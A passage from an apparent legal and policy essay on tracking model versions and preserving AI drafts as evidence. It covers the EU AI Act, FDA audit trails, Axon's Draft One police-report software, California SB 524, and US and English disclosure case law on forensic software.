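The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends the idea of planned change beyond medicine. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must assess the system against the Act's requirements before release and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that for most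 of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including nearly all those in law enforcement, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to agree to the limits.

Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI that law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. This entry seems to cover a program that checks photographs for alteration, even if a private laboratory runs it for the police. It probably does not cover a tool that drafts an officer's report, because the tool writes evidence rather than evaluating it. The same may be true of the toxicology clerk's chart descriptions. The entry does not cover defence experts' tools, because those experts do not act for law enforcement. The Act also exempts listed tools that pose no significant risk, such as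 those that perform a narrow procedural task.

A police force that uses a general-purpose chatbot for this work could become the provider under Article 25, which gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The force would then be responsible for assessing substantial modifications to a model that an outside company updates.

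Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify substantial modifications, but it does not list the model version among the things to log. Its more detailed rules for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, require logs to include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but not the version. The provider must record the version in its technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. An investigator could match the date in the log to the version history, provided the history shows what was running on that date. The logs may be gone by the time of an investigation, since they must be kept for at least six months unless other law sets a longer period.

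The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Under that agreement, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including the evaluation of evidence, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act does not govern police forces or laboratories in England and Wales.

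### Audit trails for electronic records in medicine

The main American rule on audit trails in regulated medicine is 21 CFR Part 11, an FDA regulation from 1997. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as a drug factory's batch records or clinical trial data, so it does not govern most notes in a hospital's patient files. Section 11.10 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operators' entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Firms must also validate their systems and keep a dated history of changes to system documentation. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

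None of these provisions expressly requires a firm to record which model version produced an entry. The audit trail records operators' actions, and an update by the provider is not one of them. For software on its own computers, a firm can usually work out which version was installed by checking a record's time stamp against the software's change history. For a hosted model, this works only if the provider has published the date of every change. The FDA also announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's requirements on validation and audit trails, though the underlying rules about each kind of record still apply.

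In the United States, the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers ordinary patient records. It requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient information, but it does not mention model versions either. A hospital could therefore meet its audit duties and still be unable to tell which model drafted a sentence in a patient's notes. Saving the model identifier that the service returns with each answer would close much of this gap with little effort, although the hospital would still rely on the provider to report the model accurately.

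### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules of this kind rely on terms such as "substantial modification" without tying them to measurable behaviour. The European Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, based on computing power, mainly concerns further training and does not cover many changes to the system layer. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty for the provider.

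A capability trigger applies when an update moves the model's benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly changes how it refuses a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a dangerous ability it previously lacked. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the model. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount while its name stays the same, for example because it follows a required output format less reliably. The provider must then update its documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider alters parts of the system around the model, such as hidden instructions, filters, search, routing or the computing budget for each answer. The provider must log and disclose the alteration within a fixed period, even if nobody has shown that behaviour changed.

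Any thresholds Abraham and Bucknall give are only illustrations, and they leave open who decides which behaviours matter. They also expect some providers to keep the model steady on the reference prompts while its responses to other prompts drift. Changing the reference prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders hold secret ones, would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

The image bug of September 2026 is a fair test of the scheme. Image encoding is not among the scheme's listed components, though a regulator could easily add it. The drift trigger would have caught the bug only if the fixed prompts had included images. Even then, a model can perform consistently on a general set of images while it starts to misread overlapping peaks on a toxicology chart, and a trigger set for all customers is unlikely to cover such a specialised task.

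The duties are also weaker than the FDA's for someone who depends on the output. A device maker tests a change before releasing it, whereas drift and component triggers mainly require a provider to say what it has changed. A laboratory would learn that it needed to revalidate sooner than it would after a silent update, but it would still have to do the revalidation itself. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because many providers' terms restrict benchmarking. They suggest that the protection might depend on non-commercial intent, which could exclude a private forensic laboratory.

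### When the user does not control the model

The FDA's plan works because one company trains the model, holds the test data, decides when to release a version and can restore the old one. A laboratory that sends charts to a hosted model controls only its own test data. The provider controls training, releases and whether an old version can be restored, and it has not agreed to any standard of accuracy for reading charts.

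The manufacturer of an authorised device has a legal duty to follow its plan, which protects a hospital that buys the device but not one whose staff draft notes with a general chatbot. A device maker that builds its product on another company's hosted model answers to the FDA for a model it does not control. If the provider retires the snapshot, the maker must make a new submission unless its plan already covers the replacement. The guidance mentions updated cloud infrastructure as something a plan may cover, but replacing the model is a much larger change. For such a company, a contract that guarantees notice and a period when both versions run would probably matter more than the wording of the plan.

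A laboratory can still borrow the method. It could pin a snapshot and, before any update arrives, write a standing protocol listing the changes it will consider, such as a move to the provider's next snapshot. The protocol would name a sealed set of charts that nobody has used to adjust the prompt, and would set pass marks against the original validation. It would also need a fallback that the laboratory controls, such as a toxicologist reading the charts or an open-weight model. This would fit the Forensic Science Regulator's Code and save time designing each revalidation, though not running it. It would help less when the provider alters the system layer beneath a pinned snapshot, because the laboratory would have no release to hold back and could only stop using the service once its control charts shifted.

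Updates also serve a different purpose in medicine than in forensic work. A better alarm helps an intensive-care patient even if the last version gave many false alarms. A defendant's laboratory report came from the old version, and a better version doesn't correct it, though it may suggest that the report contains errors. If a new version separates overlapping peaks more accurately, someone has to decide which earlier cases to reopen. The FDA's question about rerunning earlier patients' data is therefore worth asking in forensic work too. To act on it, a laboratory would need the original charts and the old model's outputs.

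## Keep the first draft and make a person answer for the record

Keeping an old model's outputs takes little more than storage. Some legislators, police chiefs and vendors think a saved output is enough if a named person checks and signs the final record. On this view, it hardly matters that the model might write something different next year, because the court wants to know whether the record is true, and a lawyer can ask the person who signed it.

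The view suits police reports better than laboratory results. An officer who signs an account of an arrest was there, and usually has a recording to check it against. Mike Vranish, the police chief in Evanston, Wyoming, whose department is testing a report-writing tool, said that a camera cannot smell alcohol on a driver's breath, so "everything's got to be verified and validated by an actual person" (SmarterArticles, *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials*, 2026). People who agree with Vranish still differ over how much of the drafting record to keep. The main American vendor at first relied on the officer's signature and threw the draft away, and California's legislature then required police to keep it.

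### How Draft One writes a report

That vendor is Axon Enterprise, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. It launched the program Draft One in April 2024. *AI Writes the Police Report*, by the blogger rawveg, cites the company's count of roughly 600 police departments and 600,000 reports. The program uses a variant of ChatGPT, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Officers use it through Axon's online services, so police departments do not choose or hold the model.

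Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps for producing a draft. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio goes to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer picks the recordings, enters the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The program then suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or speak notes. The program writes a first-person narrative from the transcript and the notes.

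The program processes only the audio, not the video. A gesture that nobody mentions aloud will be missing from the draft unless the officer adds it, and Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. Where the audio leaves a gap, the program may insert a bracketed placeholder, and the officer cannot submit the report while any placeholder remains.

Departments can switch on further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, but moving words around counts as a change, and a department can make the threshold a recommendation instead. Axon turns the program off by default for felonies and incidents that end in an arrest, whose reports are most likely to matter in court, but a department can turn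 it on for both.

At the end, the officer types their name under a statement, which by default confirms that they reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and would testify to it if needed. This safeguard is weaker in departments that paste the text into another company's records system, because officers there can copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the program asks for a signature.

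### What Axon discarded, and what it now keeps

EFF's investigation of Draft One, published in July 2025 and drawing on police agencies' records and Axon's manuals, found that the program saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once an officer pasted the text into the report and closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which words came from the model. If a report contained a false statement, the only evidence of whether the officer or the model had introduced it was the officer's memory. An officer could also generate several drafts from one recording, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the program had interpreted the audio differently each time.

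Some departments could not identify the reports that the program had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 from a four-month period because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, an Axon representative first told them that no filter existed, then exported the list from Axon's internal data.

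Axon chose this design. At a roundtable about the product, its senior manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. The comparison is weak, because an officer's discarded sentences are the officer's own. Using Draft One is more like having someone who was not at the incident listen to the tape and write the first version. If that version differed from the officer's, a court might well want to see both. EFF asked Axon for further clarification about its logs, but Axon had not answered by the time EFF published.

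Axon has since changed the product. Its May 2026 guide describes a setting, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original draft to help departments comply with new legislation. Administrators can filter saved drafts by officer, recording or report, and download them with some accompanying data. They can also list Draft One use across the department, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. Axon's July 2026 release notes describe a new page that combines its audit trails.

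The setting is off by default. Axon says this is to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its retention rules. When turned on, it saves only the version the officer saw before editing it. The program does not store the notes the officer typed or spoke while preparing the draft, and the log shows only that the officer supplied some.

Axon's redesign saves the program's draft but not the officer's notes, so a reviewer can't always tell why the program wrote what it did. If a saved draft contains the words "he clenched his fists" and nobody says anything of the kind on the recording, the draft won't show whether the officer typed that as a note or the model made it up. An officer can also generate a report from notes alone, with no recording, and then none of the input survives.

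### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The enacted text, *California SB 524* in the AGORA database of AI laws, adds section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. The section covers programs that draft police narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It probably does not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks for a report.

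Each law enforcement agency must have a policy on the notice and signature required for reports that AI wrote wholly or partly. Such a report must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The agency can put this notice on each page or in the body of the text. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.

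The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The section defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report. Vendors may not share, sell or otherwise use the agency's data except for the agency's purposes or under a court order, though they may access it to fix faults and improve accuracy.

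Several accounts of the law get the draft rule wrong. The law firm LCW's *SB 524* (2025), for instance, told public-sector clients that they must keep every draft and that the audit trail must show who made edits. The mistake may come from an early version of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, that did require all drafts and all changes to be kept. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, shows that the bill by then covered only the first draft. A reader can therefore compare the model's version with the signed one, but cannot see what happened in between. If an officer deleted a doubtful sentence and a supervisor had it restored, both surviving texts would contain the sentence and there would be no record of the disagreement.

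The section does not require the agency to record the model version. The report must name the "specific artificial intelligence program", and the natural reading is that "Draft One" is enough. A lawyer could argue that "specific" includes the version, but the version is not one of the two entries required in the audit trail. Axon's guide does not list it among the log entries for a draft either. If Axon changed the model behind Draft One, reports written before and after the change would carry the same notice.

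This may not matter much for a single report, because a reader can compare the draft with the footage whichever model wrote it, but it matters for finding patterns across reports. If an updated model starts recording a suspect's "yeah", meant only to show he is listening, as agreement with the officer, the error will look like an isolated slip in each case. Someone comparing many drafts could find the date the error became common, and that date would point to the update even without a version number. As with hospital notes, a saved model identifier would make this far easier.

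The weakest point is that the section requires the agency to keep a record of which recording it used, but not the recording itself for as long as the report. If an agency deletes footage on a shorter schedule, no one can check the draft against it. Axon's software also has a setting that deletes saved drafts when the related footage expires, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer.

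The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and police chiefs' and officers' associations opposed it. Its author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, said it was meant to provide transparency without impairing police use of AI. In a statement from his office, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, he argued that a police report can influence whether the state takes away a person's freedom, and credited AI with reducing the time officers spend on paperwork. He wants officers to use the tool and be accountable for the result. The law does little to enforce that accountability, since it sets no penalty and does not tell a judge what to do with a report whose first draft is missing.

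Another provision protects officers by not counting the draft as the officer's statement. A defence lawyer who finds a discrepancy may therefore have trouble presenting it as the officer contradicting himself. That seems fair if the officer corrected something the model misheard, but less fair if the officer's own unsaved notes were the source.

### Other states, and prosecutors who refuse

Utah legislated first. Its SB 180, as EFF describes it, requires a disclaimer on any police report that contains AI-generated text and a certificate from the officer that they checked it for accuracy. Readers therefore know that AI wrote part of the report, but they must rely on the officer's certificate that it is accurate. California went further by requiring the first draft to be kept.

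Rules elsewhere are more limited. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a review of four states that regulated police AI early, found that only California's legislation centred on police reports as evidence. Texas concentrated on transparency and banning some uses, Colorado on discrimination by high-risk systems, and Utah on telling the public when AI is involved. Wyoming, where three police departments were testing AI tools in August 2026, had no law specifically requiring a notice or a saved draft. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments using such tools.

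Without a statute, each department sets its own practice. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, reports in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately turned off the default disclosures. Some police chiefs did not know which reports the program had drafted, because officers pasted its text into reports and presented them as their own.

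Prosecutors can impose a rule where legislators have not, because police reports come to them. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has told police that for now it will not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance, though it hopes the products will become reliable. Before the state acted, the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested only that each report include a disclosure. A ban like King County's is hard to enforce because it relies on officers to admit that they used AI.

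### Experts who sign what a chatbot wrote

Courts have long made expert witnesses answer in person for their reports, so expert testimony shows how this safeguard works in practice. In 2026 a Texas jury heard a case about a 2020 explosion that killed three people at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory. Homeowners blamed 3M, among others, for failing to service the factory's gas detection system properly. In *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, Koebler (2026) reports that 3M's expert used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report. His prompts became public in the case, and in one he asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

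According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, the plaintiffs then called him to address the matter, and the jury returned a $61.5 million verdict. It is unknown how much the prompts influenced the jury, and the plaintiffs had other arguments. But the prompts would have been just as damaging with any version of ChatGPT, and rerunning them would have added nothing. Ranson, the expert in *Matter of Weber*, avoided this kind of questioning only because he could not remember his prompts.

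The Houston case also shows a gap in California's approach. The finished report and even ChatGPT's first draft could have looked like an honest, if one-sided, opinion. The instruction given to ChatGPT showed that the conclusion was decided before the report was written. Section 13663 requires police to keep the draft but not the instruction, and Draft One discards the officer's notes, the closest thing it has to a prompt.

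Judges do not always exclude an expert's opinions when the expert has failed to check AI output. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a federal ruling on an expert, Dr Sawyer, whose report cited sources that an AI tool had invented. The court declined to exclude his opinions because it found that they otherwise rested on sound scientific method. It thought that the failure might justify an award of costs and that the defence could cross-examine him about it. An appeal became moot when the district judge disposed of the case on other grounds. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes court responses ranging from a mild rebuke to excluding the expert's opinions altogether, which can end a patent case.

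### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. While preparing for SB 524, the California committee heard about one such draft. A patient with HIV had mentioned pine needles in his or her yard, and the program recorded an "intravenous drug user". This is a single anecdote from a hearing, but a hurried doctor could believe such a false statement, and a later doctor who read it in the file would have no reason to question it.

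Section 13663 covers only law enforcement, so it does not require a hospital to keep the draft or the audio. The draft would show that the program introduced the phrase and the doctor missed it, but only the audio would show that the patient had been talking about the garden. If the hospital deletes the recording once the doctor has signed, it still has a clear record of who is responsible, but it can no longer check the note against what the patient said. Only the patient could then catch a mistake, and the patient may not see the note for years.

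### Do people catch the errors?

All of this assumes that the person who signs reads carefully and notices what is wrong. The best direct evidence on police reports concerns supervisors. In May 2026 Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and five colleagues released *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*. According to SmarterArticles, they gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 reviewers of sergeant's rank or above, who averaged 21.8 years' experience approving reports. The reviewers did not know which reports had been drafted with Draft One.

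The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. In a text analysis, those reports were wordier, more complex and harder to read. Yet the reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports had involved AI.

The ratings suggest that experienced supervisors sense weaker work, which is some support for human review. But the supervisors could not tell where it came from, so a notice on the report gives them information they would otherwise lack, and a prosecutor who refuses AI narratives cannot expect to spot them by reading. The study is a limited test of the safeguard because ratings are opinions rather than counts of errors, only 20 reports came from the program, and the reviewers had not attended the incidents. It does not measure how many mistakes an officer finds in a draft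 about his or her own arrest.

Police catch the absurd errors. In January 2026, police in Heber City, Utah, described a draft report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. SmarterArticles contrasts this with a draft in which a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. A tired officer could easily miss that error, and it could help to justify a shooting.

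Axon's inserted errors are as easy to spot as the frog. An officer who deletes the trained squirrels shows that they looked at the page, which has some value, but not that they compared it with the recording. A harder test would be simple to build. The software could insert a plausible false detail, record whether the officer tried to submit the report without removing it, and then block the report as it does now. After a few hundred reports, a department would know how often its officers miss such errors, which no current safeguard measures.

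Careful checking takes time, and vendors sell these programs as a way to save it. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) notes Axon's claim that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report. The company's estimate of 300,000 hours saved works out at half an hour per report, but it comes from customer surveys. In July 2025, the Assembly committee found only one randomised trial of whether AI speeds up police report writing. That trial, *No Man's Hand* (Adams and other colleagues, 2024), found no measurable difference in the time officers took. The committee also noted modest results for medical scribes, which saved doctors between 5 and 20 minutes a day.

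The committee thought that the need to review and edit might explain the missing savings. If so, the result is reassuring, because it means officers were doing the review that the safeguard requires. A department that reports large savings should ask where they came from, since some may come from faster typing and some from less careful reading. A saved first draft helps to tell these apart. A supervisor can see how much officers changed, and can check a sample of drafts and signed reports against the footage to count the errors they missed. Repeating the count every few months would show whether the errors had changed along with the model. The department would then be doing something close to the revalidation that this view was supposed to make unnecessary, though with its own finished cases and without the provider's help.

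Making a person answer for a record also requires someone to question that person. Ferguson points out that more than 95 per cent of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, and that in many minor cases the police report alone is the basis for the charge, the decision to hold the defendant before trial, the plea and the sentence. The officer has signed a promise to testify to the report's accuracy, but in most of these cases no lawyer will question the officer under oath.

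## Give the defence what it needs to test the tool

At trial, the defence lawyer needs information about the tool to question the officer or the expert. American defence groups argue that the accused should learn which software helped to build the prosecution's case and be able to test how well it works. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, told the New Jersey Supreme Court that a face-search system police had used to search for a man was "unquestionably relevant and material" to his defence. EPIC (2025), a privacy group writing with EFF and a national association of defence lawyers, argued in the same case that accuracy differs substantially between the systems police use, so each search carries its own risk of error.

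On this view the accused needs the version that produced the evidence, because a newer one may make different mistakes. If that version no longer exists, the defence has lost evidence, much as it would if a laboratory threw away a blood sample before the defence's expert could test it. The comparison fits a face-search score better than a police report, which a lawyer can still check against the footage. The defence can find out how much a score depended on a retouched photograph only by running the program again.

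### American duties and a retired model

Suppose an American toxicology laboratory uses a hosted model to read a defendant's chart in March, and the provider shuts down that version in September, four months before the trial.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later decisions extended the rule to evidence that undermines a witness, and defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. *Brady* would probably require the prosecutor to disclose laboratory tests showing that the model misread overlapping peaks, or an email from the provider admitting a fault that affected charts in March. But *Brady* doesn't oblige anyone to create evidence, and it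 is hard to describe the retired snapshot as favourable when nobody knows whether a rerun would have helped this defendant. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that prosecutors need not disclose material that only impeaches witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty, and most cases end in guilty pleas.

Under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, if the defence asks, the government must let it inspect the results of scientific tests that the government possesses or controls, if they are material to preparing the defence or the government will use them at trial. Since December 2022 the government must also give a complete statement of its expert's opinions, and the bases and reasons for them, early enough for the defence to respond. If the toxicologist relied on the model's reading, that reading is one of the bases, so a judge could reasonably expect the statement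 to include the prompt and the snapshot's identifier. But the rule doesn't mention software versions, and it applies only in federal courts. Most criminal cases are in state courts, which have their own rules.

The Supreme Court has said less about evidence that the state fails to keep. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), police had tested drivers' breath with a machine and not saved the samples. The Court found no violation. It held that the state must keep only evidence whose value to the defence was apparent before its destruction, and which the defendant could not replace by other reasonable means. It noted that the drivers could inspect the machine and its calibration results and question the officer. The defendant in the toxicology case could not inspect the machine, so she meets the second condition better than the drivers did. She would probably fail the first, because nothing suggested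 in September that the snapshot would help her.

*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) is a bigger obstacle. Police had failed to refrigerate a child victim's clothing, and later tests on it yielded nothing useful. The Court held that losing evidence that is only potentially useful does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. In 2000 newer DNA technology cleared Larry Youngblood, who had been convicted in the case. A provider that retires a model on its normal schedule is not acting in bad faith towards a defendant it has never heard of, and a laboratory that forgets the shutdown date is only careless. Some states give defendants more protection. Tennessee's Supreme Court decided in 1999 to weigh the degree of negligence, the importance of the lost evidence and the strength of the rest of the case. A defendant there would have a stronger claim if the laboratory had six months'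 notice and ignored a request to rerun the chart.

The argument that losing a version means losing evidence is therefore weak under the federal Constitution once the version has gone, but much more useful beforehand. A defence lawyer who learns the snapshot's name in April can ask the laboratory, and if necessary the judge, to have the chart run several more times before September and the answers saved.

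### When a vendor holds the material

These disclosure duties mostly cover what the prosecution has or can get. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to learn of favourable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. Courts disagree about how far this duty extends beyond the police.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) discusses an earlier drink-driving case, *State v. Robertson*. In that case the same court held that a private company's repair records for a breath tester fell outside the prosecution's *Brady* duty to disclose, and that the driver should have subpoenaed the company. The driver also wanted test data, but it no longer existed because every recalibration erased such data. In Arteaga's case, New Jersey detectives sent video of a robbery to a New York police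 unit, which returned his photograph as a "possible match". The State again argued that the defendant should use a subpoena. This time the court treated the New York unit as part of the prosecution team and put the burden on the State, because face search was novel and untested and evidence of its errors might clear him.

A company that runs a hosted model processes the material in the particular case, as the New York unit did. But like the repair company, it is serving a customer and knows nothing about the prosecution. Courts will probably treat it as an outside contractor by default. A firm hired to analyse the evidence in a named case is closer to the prosecution team.

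The company that sells a tool often runs it on another company's model. Axon's Draft One, for example, runs on a variant of ChatGPT. Mark Abramowitz, a lawyer who represents claimants, testified to the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) about a draft rule on machine-generated evidence. He noted that ChatGPT works inside many other firms' programs and asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its source code or training materials. The draft rule does not address this. A defendant can subpoena the model's provider, but a federal judge will expect the request to name specific, relevant documents, and the defence may not know that they exist. A police force or laboratory could avoid some of this difficulty by obtaining a contractual right to the provider's version records, since it would then be hard to argue that those records were outside its control.

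### Duties in England and Wales

Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, a prosecutor must disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the accused's. The duty continues throughout the trial. After serving a defence statement, the accused can ask the court to order disclosure of particular items.

A Code of Practice under the Act requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. They must keep relevant material at least until a convicted person leaves custody or, for other sentences, until six months after conviction. This material includes draft witness statements that differ from the final version. An English officer who uses AI to draft a statement therefore seems to have a duty to keep the draft, much as Californian police now do,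 although the Code's drafters did not have such tools in mind.

Under the Code, an officer who believes that a third party has relevant material should also have that party told of the investigation and invited to keep the material. In the toxicology example, the police could write to the provider before September, but the provider would be free to ignore the letter. Under the 2024 Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure, prosecutors should take reasonable steps to get such material and consider a witness summons if the holder refuses. A summons from an English court has little force against a company in California, and a formal request to the American authorities takes time. In *R v Alibhai* (2004), a case about counterfeit Microsoft software, the Court of Appeal also allowed prosecutors a "margin of consideration" in deciding how far to pursue a third party.

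The duty to follow reasonable lines of inquiry may be more useful to the defence than any power to compel a provider. Checking whether the provider announced a fault in the days around the test would be a modest inquiry. For example, anyone investigating a chart that GPT-6 Sol read on 24 September 2026 could have found the image bug in OpenAI's public changelog.

If evidence is missing, the accused can ask the judge to stop the case as an abuse of process. Under *R (Ebrahim) v Feltham Magistrates' Court* (2001), the judge first asks whether the police or prosecutor had a duty to obtain or keep the evidence. If they breached that duty, the judge asks whether a fair trial is still possible. Unlike *Youngblood*, *Ebrahim* does not require bad faith, but judges usually conclude that the trial itself can deal with the missing evidence.

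### Trade secrets in court

Four disputes over access show when a vendor's claim to secrecy succeeds. The earliest involved the Alcotest, a machine that New Jersey police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Its manufacturer, Draeger, refused to show the source code to twenty defendants who were challenging the machine. A retired judge therefore had to rely on tests with samples of known alcohol content, and he found the machine reliable. After Draeger joined the case, the New Jersey Supreme Court let independent experts examine the code, but its 2007 order in *State v. Chun* confined them to versions 3.8 and 3.11, which police had used in the cases at issue.

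They found one fault that could produce a wrong result. When a driver's first two breath samples disagreed, the machine took a third, and a programming error could then corrupt the final figure. Justice Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, upheld the machine subject to conditions. The State had to recalculate the result in every pending case with a third sample, which it could do because each report printed all the individual measurements. Future reports had to show the software version, only Draeger could alter the software, and the State had to give specific notice of each revision, since a generic notice "will not suffice". Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers, and prosecutors had to produce twelve documents about the machine's condition in every case. These orders remain a good model for version disclosure.

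Carrying them out was harder. In 2013 defendants complained to the New Jersey Supreme Court that the State had never made the software changes, and the State replied that Draeger would stop servicing the machine after 2016. According to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013), the court again found the test reliable. The State then bought a newer model, and in 2023 the court paused many prosecutions that relied on it so that a judge could examine it. The defendant, Colleen Cunningham, spent two years asking the State to pay for her experts, then gave up. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice and Order* (2025) dismissed the case, and the prosecutions resumed without the examination. Access to a machine does little for defendants who cannot pay an expert to test it.

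Courts in neighbouring states have made opposite rulings on the DNA program TrueAllele. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case before the New Jersey Appellate Division, the prosecution's expert was the co-founder of Cybergenetics, which makes the program. He estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read its 170,000 lines of code. The company offered to let the defence inspect the code under supervision and video recording, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for any breach. The court instead ordered access to the code, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. It reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing, and that a protective order could do this without withholding the material from the defence. It also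 mattered that Pickett's expert had explained in detail what he needed.

The court relied on experience with other software as well. Defence experts had found serious faults in New York City's own DNA program after a federal judge gave them access to its code. The court also cited errors in STRmix, a competing program, though STRmix (2021) replied that some statements about it in the outside briefs were incorrect. Upturn, a technology policy group, argued in one of those briefs that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the State had cited, so the studies had tested earlier code.

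A year later New York's highest court refused John Wakefield the same code. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote in *People v Wakefield* that the code fell outside the discovery statute then in force because the company held it and the prosecution did not. She added that Wakefield had not filed a motion showing why he needed it and had called no expert at the hearing on the program's reliability. About 25 validation studies, four of them independent, had shown that the program worked on known samples. The court also rejected his argument that the code was itself a witness whom he had a right to confront.

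Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed on access but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. She wrote that TrueAllele had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999, and that its developers, according to their founder, "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones. If the company had replaced the version used on Wakefield's samples, the defence could not have tested it even if it had won access to the code. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) treats it as an open question whether a future defendant could get the code under a protective order.

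The State never claimed that it could not obtain the information in Arteaga's case, so secrecy did not decide it. His lawyers had asked for thirteen items, including the software's name and version, its source code, its error rates, every edited copy of the photograph and the full list of candidates. The State had supplied two, and the court ordered it to supply the other eleven. Lower courts then began to treat disclosure of the thirteen items as automatic.

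In June 2026, Justice Fasciale (2026), who had also written the *Pickett* decision, rejected a fixed checklist for disclosure in the New Jersey Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a murder had run a face search on a photograph from Instagram, and Miles ranked eighth of ten in one set of results. The court ordered the State to disclose the tool's name, maker, version numbers, performance measures, database and operator, and how police had used it. It said this information "will, in most cases, constitute the minimum necessary" for a fair trial. It reversed the order to disclose the source code because Miles had not yet shown a particular need for it. His own lawyer had told the court that he didn't know how helpful the code would be. The defence may first have to find out which system was used. In this case, the state police had found no record of a search,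 and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

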